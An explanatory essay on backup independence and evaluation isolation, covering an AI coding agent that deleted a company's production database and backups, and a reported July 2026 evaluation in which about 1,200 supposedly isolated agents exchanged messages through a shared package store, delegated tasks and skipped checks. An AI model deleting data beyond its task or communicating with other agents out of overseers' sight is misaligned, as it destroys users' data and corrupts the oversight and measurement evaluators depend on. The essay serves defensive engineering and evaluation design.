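The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent a day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He blamed Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, for storing a volume's backups on that same volume.

Railway's *Backups* documentation supports him on this point, stating that the backups are copy-on-write and that wiping a volume deletes all of them. Like the workspace snapshot that shared 98 GB with the live files, they take up little extra space because they are not full copies.

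Railway's post about the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a less drastic loss. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" to the customer, but that Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who never set up backups.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane and Railway's chief executive both say this took 30 minutes from when the two of them made contact, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had still been unable to tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

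It is unclear from the accounts whether Railway restored the volume's own backups or the offsite ones. Either way, Crane's data survived in copies that he could not see, test or restore himself. Customers should plan according to the documentation, because they cannot check anything beyond it.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API (the interface for other software) carried them out immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and the backups. The delay would have saved the data of PocketOS, which contacted Railway within ten minutes, but not that of a company that noticed the loss three days later.

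### How much a third copy helps

Suppose each copy of an archive has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, for reasons that affect only that copy. If nobody replaces a failed copy during the year, the chance of losing two copies is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Now add a 0.2% chance of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password. With n copies, the chance of losing everything is

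P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where p is 0.01, the chance that one copy fails by itself, and c is 0.002, the chance of the shared event.

| Copies | Chance of total loss without the shared event | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0120 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0020 |

A third copy would cut the risk to the archive by a factor of 100 if the shared event could not happen. Because it can, a third copy cuts the risk by only about 5%, while halving the chance of the shared event would cut it nearly in half.

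Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006), in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that includes repairs. In this model, data survive as long as somebody replaces each failed copy before the remaining ones fail. For r copies, the mean time to data loss is roughly

MTTDL = MV × (α × MV / MRV)^(r − 1)

MV is the mean time until a copy fails, and MRV is the mean time to repair it. The factor α measures how independent the copies' failures are. If α is 1, the failure of one copy does not make the others more likely to fail. If α is 0.1, the next failure comes ten times sooner on average.

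For example, suppose a copy fails once in ten years on average and takes 3.65 days to replace, so that MV is 1,000 times MRV:

| α | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
| 0.1 | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 1,000 years |

Three copies with an α of 0.01 are ten times worse than two independent ones. In practice, α is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues use 0.1, a value from earlier work, in their own example, but calculate that α could be as low as about 0.000002 for the disks they consider.

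The model also covers damage that nobody notices at first. For two mirrored disks, the estimated mean time to data loss is 32 years if nobody checks the copies, which gives a 79% chance of loss within 50 years. Checking three times a year raises the mean to about 6,129 years and lowers the 50-year risk to 0.8%. With the same checks but an α of 0.1 instead of 1, the mean falls to 613 years and the risk rises to 7.8%.

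These figures are best used to compare designs. In *Mean time to meaningless*, Greenan, Plank and Wylie criticise using this measure for estimates that span centuries or millennia. Baker and colleagues call α a vast simplification. Including α makes the next failure come sooner but still leaves some time for repair, whereas a single command that deletes every copy leaves none. The simpler formula with c is therefore more suitable for stolen passwords and mistaken commands, although nobody can measure c precisely.

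### Shared chunks

With copy-on-write, a snapshot shares blocks with the live data. Deduplication can make unrelated files share blocks too. The storage software splits every file into chunks, computes a digest of each, and stores a chunk only if its digest is new. Otherwise it records a reference to the existing chunk. If an administrator copies a 200 GB weights file into three folders, the system may hold one set of chunks and three lists of references.

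When several files share a stored chunk, damage to that chunk affects all of them. *Reducing Data Fragmentation in Data Deduplication Systems via Partial Repetition and Coding* (2024) describes this vulnerability in systems that keep only one replica of each chunk. *Modeling the Fault Tolerance Consequences of Deduplication* points out that this sharing can make a data loss more severe.

Deduplication can also spread one file over many disks, because its chunks stay wherever the system first stored them. *Reliability analysis of deduplicated and erasure-coded storage* (2010) notes that this may make the file less reliable. A file on one disk with a 1% chance of failing has a 1% chance of being lost. If its chunks are on 20 such disks and there are no spare copies, the chance of losing part of it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

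Deduplication's effect on the reliability of a whole storage system is less clear. Fu, Han and colleagues call it debatable in *A Simulation Analysis of Redundancy and Reliability in Primary Storage Deduplication*. They simulated disk faults with and without deduplication, using snapshots of real file systems. Deduplication consistently reduced the damage from sector errors, which make small areas of a disk unreadable. A file with repeated content takes up fewer sectors after deduplication, so a random error is less likely to hit it.

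#### Protecting the most important chunks

The simplest remedy is to keep extra copies of the chunks that matter most. *Providing High Reliability in a Minimum Redundancy Archival Storage System* (2006) proposes choosing the number of copies of each chunk according to how much data its loss would destroy. A chunk that appears in 500 models might get four copies, and one that appears in a single model two.

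*Improving Reliability of Deduplication-based Storage Systems with Per-File Parity* (2018) suggests storing recovery data for each file. Before deduplication, the software divides the file's chunks into groups and combines each group into a parity chunk, which has a 1 wherever an odd number of the group's chunks do. If a group contains 0110 and 1010, its parity is 1100. If the system loses 1010, it can combine 0110 and 1100 in the same way to get it back. Each parity chunk can replace only one missing chunk in its group, but a chunk that many files use belongs to many groups, so the system has several ways to recover it.

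Extra copies and parity both protect against faulty disks. But if an agent deletes the volume that holds the chunks, the copies and parity will be lost too unless they are stored elsewhere.

#### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Model hubs store many versions of the same weights, so deduplication can save them a lot of space. Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, splits files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores each distinct chunk once. Most chunks in a fine-tuned model's file will match the original if the developer trained only the last few layers, but almost none will if training changed nearly every weight, even slightly.

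A repository can still save space in the second case by storing only the differences between the fine-tuned weights and the base model. But anyone who loses the base model loses every version that depends on it. The same applies to adapters, small files of extra weights that many people publish instead of a full fine-tuned model, so an archive that contains an adapter and only a link to its base model is incomplete.

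On a large hub, a chunk that the system stores once usually still has several physical copies, because the underlying cloud storage replicates it. These copies protect the chunk from a disk failure but not from an error in the deduplication software, which typically deletes a chunk when no file refers to it any more. If a bug makes the software miss some references, it can delete a chunk that hundreds of models still need, and the cloud storage will then remove every physical copy.

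#### Using the savings for more copies

Deduplication can also make an archive safer, because the money it saves can pay for more copies. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a 100 GB model, and each later version shares 90% of its chunks with the first. Storing them separately takes 1,000 GB. Deduplication reduces this to 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 GB, so the developer could store five complete sets in 950 GB.

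Five deduplicated sets, each held by a different organisation, are much safer than one set without deduplication, but only if the developer never deduplicates between sets.

Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for cheap disks. At 2005 prices, an enterprise disk cost about 14 times as much per byte as a consumer disk. It had a 3% chance of failing within five years, compared with 7% for the consumer disk. Two consumer disks that fail independently would cost about a seventh as much as the enterprise disk and have only a 0.5% chance of both failing in that time, even if nobody replaced the first one to fail.

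### Shared volumes, tokens and keys

Crane's case shows how much can depend on a single volume. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for Postgres users, describes three kinds of backup. Volume backups are the copy-on-write snapshots. Point-in-time recovery keeps full backups and a continuous record of changes in a storage bucket, so a user can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. A logical dump is an export of the database that the user can store anywhere. The guide says that only offsite dumps survive if someone deletes the volume or the project, the group of services the volume belongs to.

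However, a user who follows the guide's instructions for automatic dumps creates the bucket inside the same project. Deleting the project would presumably delete the bucket too. The guide also mentions the option of storage outside Railway, which is the better choice for evidence.

#### Tokens that can do more than intended

According to Abdelwahab, the token in the PocketOS incident had access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment (such as staging), but he admits that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose. A token for staging alone could not have deleted the production volume. However, a token for the production project might still delete it, even if the token's owner only wanted to manage web addresses. Crane therefore wants tokens that permit only certain actions.

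Even a provider may be wrong about what a credential can do. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October 2026. The attacker obtained a credential meant to let build servers do only the work needed to complete builds. Another internal system also accepted it, and the attacker used this to read stored records of other customers' builds.

During the attack, the intruder decrypted variables (settings that often contain passwords) from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces. In Railway's recommended setup for automatic dumps, the backup job keeps the keys to the storage bucket in variables. A company could therefore store its dumps with another provider and still lose them to an intruder who broke into Railway. As with a harness that uploads logs, the backup job's key should only allow it to add files.

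#### One encryption key for every copy

Baker and colleagues point out that if every copy is encrypted with the same key, losing the key makes them all useless. This can easily happen to an otherwise well-planned archive. For example, a company might store copies with three providers on three continents but keep the only key in a password manager that just one employee can open.

Using a different key for each copy limits the damage from a lost key, but anyone who steals one key can read the whole archive. The company can instead split a single key into three shares, any two of which can reconstruct it. The company can then lose one share without losing the archive, and a thief with one share can read nothing.

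### Shared software and cloud accounts

Copies can also share the software used to find or reach them. Less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, this kind of dependency made the services of all Railway's customers unreachable. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May in an automated action that affected many accounts. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it.

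Railway ran its customers' programs on Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own hardware. The programs on Amazon's cloud and Railway's hardware kept running. But Railway's network needed a list of where each program was, and the software that supplied it ran on Google Cloud. The network had a saved copy, which began to expire at 22:35, about 25 minutes after the first alarms. Users then could not reach programs in any of the three places.

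Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but engineers had to recover the disks, machines and network connections separately. The outage lasted about eight hours. Railway had spread its databases over several availability zones, which are groups of data centres set up so that a failure in one group should not affect the others. This protects against a fire or power cut in one zone, but not against the suspension of the account that holds all the databases.

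Railway reported that all its disks were ready again by 23:54, so most of the harm came from lost access. But the outage also reset the records of which users had accepted Railway's terms of service, which could matter in a dispute.

The recovery also depended on GitHub, which had nothing to do with the original fault. Railway uses GitHub for sign-in, and some users could not log in because GitHub limited the surge of requests. An investigator with an urgent deadline could face a similar delay even if every copy of the evidence is intact.

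Khanduri and De Arkland say Railway will extend its databases to Amazon's cloud and its own hardware, and plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup for connecting users to their programs. These changes would make another suspension much less disruptive, but they would not protect copies from a fault in Railway's own software, which would still manage all three.

#### Distance and staff

Storing copies far apart helps, but staff also need to be able to reach them. Baker and colleagues describe a New York data centre that was destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work switched correctly to a second centre across the river, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching it, and eventually it could not keep running without them.

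Machines in one building also share equipment. Baker and colleagues cite a study of 368 disks at the University of California, Berkeley, in which a single power outage accounted for 22% of all machine restarts over six months.

#### Replication that spreads mistakes

Many storage systems keep two copies identical by sending every change from one to the other. This works well if a disk fails, because the second copy is up to date. But if an agent overwrites a log with a false one, the second copy may contain the same false log a second later, because the replication software cannot distinguish a mistaken change from a correct one.

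Delaying replication helps if somebody notices the problem in time. Keeping old versions is better, as long as nobody who can change the live files can also delete the old versions. Released weights don't need continuous replication. Their custodian can copy them once to each location, check the digests and then lock the copies.

### Testing whether copies are independent

#### Mapping failure domains

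A custodian first needs a list of the copies. *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* (2012) distinguishes the survival of data from the reliability of any one storage system, because data usually exist in more than one system. It also presents a method for tracking every copy and its condition. The custodian can then list the events that might destroy or lock each copy.

Suppose a company has four copies of an incident archive, all encrypted with the same key:

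- A is on the original volume.
- B is a snapshot of that volume.
- C is in another region, under the same cloud account.
- D is with a different cloud company.

The same email address can reset the administrator's password for both cloud accounts.

| Event | Copies it could destroy or make unreadable |
|---|---|
| A shared disk block fails | A, B |
| Someone deletes the volume | A, B |
| Someone closes the first cloud account | A, B, C |
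| The company loses the encryption key | A, B, C, D |
| An intruder takes over the email address | A, B, C, D |

Each row is a failure domain. The archive is safe from any single event only if no row contains every copy, but two rows do. The company could fix both problems by giving D its own encryption key and an administrator with a separate email address. Moving C to a third region would not change which copies share a row.

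The custodian can also look for hidden sharing by measuring disk usage. If three copies of a 200 GB file add only a little over 200 GB, they almost certainly share blocks or chunks. Cloud customers often cannot see physical usage, because the provider may charge for every copy at full size even if it stores the data once. They can ask the provider, or place a copy with another company instead.

#### Comparing digests

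Regular digest checks can reveal damage while there is still a good copy to repair it from. The custodian should compare each copy with the other copies and with the signed manifest from the day of capture. If replication has spread a false log to every location, the copies will match each other but not the manifest.

Matching digests don't show that copies are independent, because three files that share one set of chunks all give the same correct digest. The custodian therefore also needs the map of failure domains.

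Checking a copy can damage it. Baker and colleagues warn that fetching, mounting and reading offline copies such as tapes exposes them to handling errors and wear. They recommend disks for copies that need frequent checks. An offline copy is still useful against an agent or intruder with network access, but if it is checked less often, damage may go unnoticed for longer.

#### Restore drills

A copy can match its digest and still be useless if nobody has the key or the right software. Railway's guide recommends regular practice restores. The user exports the database, loads the export into an empty test database, compares each table's row count with that of the live system, and looks at some recent entries. The user also records how long the restore took and how old the export was. For PocketOS, the export would have been three months old.

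This drill creates the test database on the same server as the original, so it shows that the export is readable but not that the company could recover without that server. The row counts it uses are the database's estimates, so for evidence, investigators should use exact counts or digests of the exported tables.

A stricter drill imitates the loss of the main account:

1. Someone who does not normally run the system starts with an empty machine that has no access to the original account.
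2. They get the copy, its encryption key, the signed manifest and the necessary software from wherever the company says these are.
3. They check the digests, then load the model, start the database or verify the log's hash chain.
4. They write down how long each step took and anything they had to fetch from the original account.

Anything on that last list is a shared dependency. It might be a password manager, a software package or a setup guide that exists only in the company's internal wiki.

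Railway's documentation is inconsistent about whether restoring an older backup deletes newer ones. Its Postgres guide says that the restore removes them, while its general page on backups says that they stay with the previous volume. Because a restore could destroy evidence, an investigator should export the newest backup first, even in a drill. Point-in-time recovery, where available, is safer because it creates a new database beside the original and leaves the original running. If someone switched it on beforehand, an investigator can use it to see the data as they were a minute before an agent's change.

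#### Checking what each credential can delete

To check whether one credential could destroy everything, the custodian needs a list of all the credentials that people, programs and agents hold. The list needs to include tokens in forgotten files, like the one in the PocketOS incident, and anything that can create or reset other credentials, such as an administrator's email account.

For each credential, the custodian notes which copies it could delete, overwrite or unlock, and which encryption keys it could destroy. The documentation is a good start, but a test with worthless data gives better evidence. Crane misjudged his own token, and Railway's systems accepted a build credential they should have rejected. For the test, the custodian sets up a small volume in a separate test account, with the same kinds of backup and token as the real archive, and tries to delete the volume with each token.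 They then check from a different account whether the backups still exist.

On Railway's system as it was in early April 2026, such a test would have taken a few minutes and shown the volume gone, apparently along with its backups. Companies should repeat the test whenever they change provider, add an agent or issue a new kind of token, and whenever the provider changes its deletion rules. They should count the remaining copies only after any deletion delay has ended.

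## When separate test runs share writable storage

Shared storage can make test runs, like backups, look more independent than they are. An evaluator may start 100 agents from identical copies of a workspace and count the results as 100 independent trials, but some of those trials are not independent if one agent can read what another wrote.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task. It gives the example of an agent that passes 75% of its trials, so the chance of passing three in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This multiplication is valid only if the trials are independent. If the agent copies the first trial's answer in the other two, right or wrong, the chance that all three pass rises to 75%, and the chance that at least one passes falls from 98% to 75%.

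### Sharing blocks and sharing a place to write

Runs can safely share data that none of them can change. Copy-on-write branches share their unchanged blocks this way. Each branch writes its changes to a private copy, so it can't use the shared blocks to pass a message to another branch.

A message needs a place that one run can write to and another can read. Test environments often contain several:

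- A cache keeps files that earlier runs downloaded, so a later run may be able to see what the others were looking for.
- A package store supplies software to many runs and may also save things that they send or request.
- Several runs may mount the same folder, for example to read a dataset or save their results.
- A database keeps one run's changes until somebody resets it.
- An agent's saved memory may carry one run's conclusions into the next if both use the same account.

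Separate runs can also share writable storage through outside services. Huang and colleagues keep each desktop branch's file changes private, but note that every branch may still send messages or submit forms. Two branches logged into the same online account could therefore edit the same document.

Agents can contaminate each other's runs without meaning to communicate. In its training records, OpenAI found agents that wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present, and sometimes began to collaborate.

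### The July 2026 evaluation

In the July evaluation, OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated environment for programs, but many containers shared a package store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to be fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the store between 8 and 13 July. Before the first message, agents could already see traces of other runs installing packages.

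Some runs continued the work of others. About ten hours after one agent opened the main message area, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget found it. The first agent sent its notes, and the second decided to skip a check that the notes described as done. Any score for the second run would therefore partly measure the first agent's work. The second agent then began assigning work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine that had received assignments originating from the second agent.

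OpenAI switched to a fresh store on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, and removed the shared credential from new runs. But by 8 July agents were communicating through the new store, which many runs could still write to. According to OpenAI, the agents had also trained during a period when an earlier message area existed, and training had reinforced their use of improvised channels.

The contamination was also uneven. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to take part in the messaging. If they had scored higher, an evaluator could not have told whether the cause was the extra reasoning or other agents' notes.

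There is strong evidence that the runs were not separate, but it is unclear how much the messages changed the scores. METR did not carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, and many of the agents in the message area stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

### The effective number of runs

Suppose that n runs have equally variable scores, with variance σ², and that every pair of runs has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is

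Var = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With independent runs, it would be σ² / n. The correlated runs therefore carry as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 runs with a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about 9.

| Correlation between runs | Effective number for 100 runs | Effective number for 1,000 runs |
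|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adding more runs soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation between runs. At a correlation of 0.1, a million runs provide less information than ten independent ones.

Real runs are rarely equally correlated. In July, some agents exchanged notes constantly while most never found the message area. The formula still works with the average correlation over all pairs if the runs have the same variance, but evaluators seldom have enough data to estimate that average well. The formula is therefore most useful for judging how serious a suspected problem could be.

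For a pass rate of 50%, 100 independent runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the runs have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the standard error rises to 16.5 points, and the 95% interval widens from about ±10 points to ±32. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages of many observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The effective number of runs here is nine, so even the wider interval is only a rough guide.

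Scores from separate runs can also be correlated when no information passes between the runs. Anthropic varied the memory available to agents on 227 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, though by only 1.54 percentage points. The memory setting affects every attempt made under it, so averaging over more attempts at the same setting cannot remove its effect.

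### Clustered standard errors

The usual correction for related results is a clustered standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies to tests of language models. The evaluator groups related results into clusters, such as all the runs of one task, and calculates

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1 / n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score of run i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average of all the scores. If runs in the same cluster tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

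Suppose an evaluator runs 20 tasks five times each. All five runs pass on ten of the tasks and fail on the other ten. The ordinary formula treats these as 100 separate results and gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The clustered formula gives 11 points, about the same as for 20 independent results.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error became 3.05 times larger. DROP is therefore only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error grew by just 10%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, is designed to handle repeated attempts at the same question.

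#### Why clustering cannot repair contaminated runs

Miller's formula assumes the clusters are independent. In July, agents with many different tasks worked together, so grouping their runs by task would leave out much of the dependence. Putting all the runs in one cluster doesn't work either. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the formula would give an error close to zero, however strongly the runs depend on each other.

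Clustering also changes only the error, not the average. Suppose an agent passes 30% of tasks alone and 60% when it can read other agents' notes. If an evaluator lets the runs share notes and reports 60%, that figure doesn't measure how well the agent works alone, even if the error is calculated correctly.

Deleting the contaminated runs can create a new bias. Suppose 78 of 100 runs are on tasks the agent passes half the time, and 22 are on tasks it never passes. The pass rate is 39%. If 20 of the runs on the impossible tasks are contaminated and the evaluator drops them, the rate rises to 39 out of 80, or 49%. The evaluator should instead repeat the contaminated runs with separate storage, or repeat the whole evaluation if it is unclear which runs were contaminated.

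### Keeping each run's changes private

Each run should have a fresh writable layer on top of shared, read-only files. The layer should hold everything the agent can change locally, including temporary files, databases and saved memory. When the run ends, the evaluator can archive the layer as evidence and give the next run an empty one.

Giving each run a private file layer doesn't isolate services that agents reach over a network. Each run needs its own copy of any database it can change. One package store can serve all the runs if the evaluators fill it beforehand and then make it read-only. A store that saves new items on request is still writable in effect, even if no agent has permission to upload to it. OpenAI says it is now isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that its high-risk runs can reach.

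Agents often need much less access than they get. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary desktop exposed over 100,000 files, while the agents they tested used orders of magnitude fewer. Evaluators can therefore remove many common folders without affecting the task.

Private layers take up fairly little storage. If 100 runs each need the same 50 GB of files and change 2 GB of them, full copies would take up 5,000 GB, but copy-on-write layers need only 50 + 100 × 2 = 250 GB. Private layers can also save time. In one test by Guo and colleagues, an agent used a chip-layout program. Forking the running program with TimeTravelContainer, rather than restarting it for every attempt, made the whole job about twice as fast on small designs and 8 to 9.4 times as fast on larger ones.

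Giving each run its own database and other services takes more memory and setup. A read-only package store can also make a task impossible if somebody forgets to include a package the task needs. Evaluators should test for this, since in July it was usually agents with impossible tasks that went looking for other routes. Anthropic advises treating a 0% pass rate over many trials as a likely sign of a broken task.

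### Checking for contamination

Before a run starts, the evaluator can compute a digest of all the files the run will be able to read. Runs of the same task should start with the same digest, so a difference may mean that an earlier run left something behind. The digest can't detect messages that arrive after the run starts. In July the agents ran in parallel and the store was new, so their starting digests could have matched even though they later exchanged thousands of messages.

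After the run, the evaluator compares every shared place with its starting version. Any change to a read-only folder means the isolation failed. In the July evaluation, such a comparison would have shown many changes. METR describes a copy of the main message area with about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of the store.

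Long evaluations need checks while they run, because contamination can spread quickly. Within three hours of the first message in the main area, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. An agent might also delete a message before anyone compares the files, so the evaluator should keep a log of reads and writes where agents cannot change it.

Marker files can show whether one run has read another's files. The evaluator puts a different long random string in each place that a run can write to, then searches the transcripts and files of all the other runs for those strings. A match is strong evidence of a path between two runs, because a long random string will not appear twice by chance. An agent may use a file's contents without repeating the marker, so finding no match is weaker evidence that the runs are isolated. Before the real evaluation, the evaluator should therefore have a simple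 program write markers in one run and try to read them from another.

If nobody took these precautions, investigators can search the transcripts afterwards. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for the name of the message area found 1,196, so contamination had spread well beyond the runs found by the first search.

METR also took 100 random messages and tried to find the action that had posted each one, to check how much the second search had missed. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity in the message area. However, some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and most transcripts had small gaps, so a run that the search did not find may still be contaminated if it had access to the store.

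### Sharing storage on purpose

Tests of isolated agents cannot show how capable or dangerous the agents are as a group, so evaluators have to let them share information. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which exchange information through an official collaboration tool. METR believes that in many cases the agents in July achieved things together that no single agent could have, even if it had run for a very long time.

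In a test of cooperation, each group counts as one trial, so 100 agents working in ten groups of ten give the evaluator ten results. Each group needs its own storage that starts fresh and that the other groups cannot access. A log of which agents read or wrote each file helps show how they cooperated.

The evaluator also needs a comparison with agents that work alone, because a larger group has more chances to succeed even if its members never help each other. If each agent has an independent 20% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A group of ten that succeeds 85% of the time has shown no benefit from cooperation. For a fair comparison, the isolated agents should have the same total computing budget and the same way of choosing a final answer.

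Evaluators can also use shared storage to test whether agents communicate without permission. They give a group of agents harmless tasks that each should do alone, leave a shared folder within reach, and watch what the agents write there. The content of the messages matters as well as their number. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.
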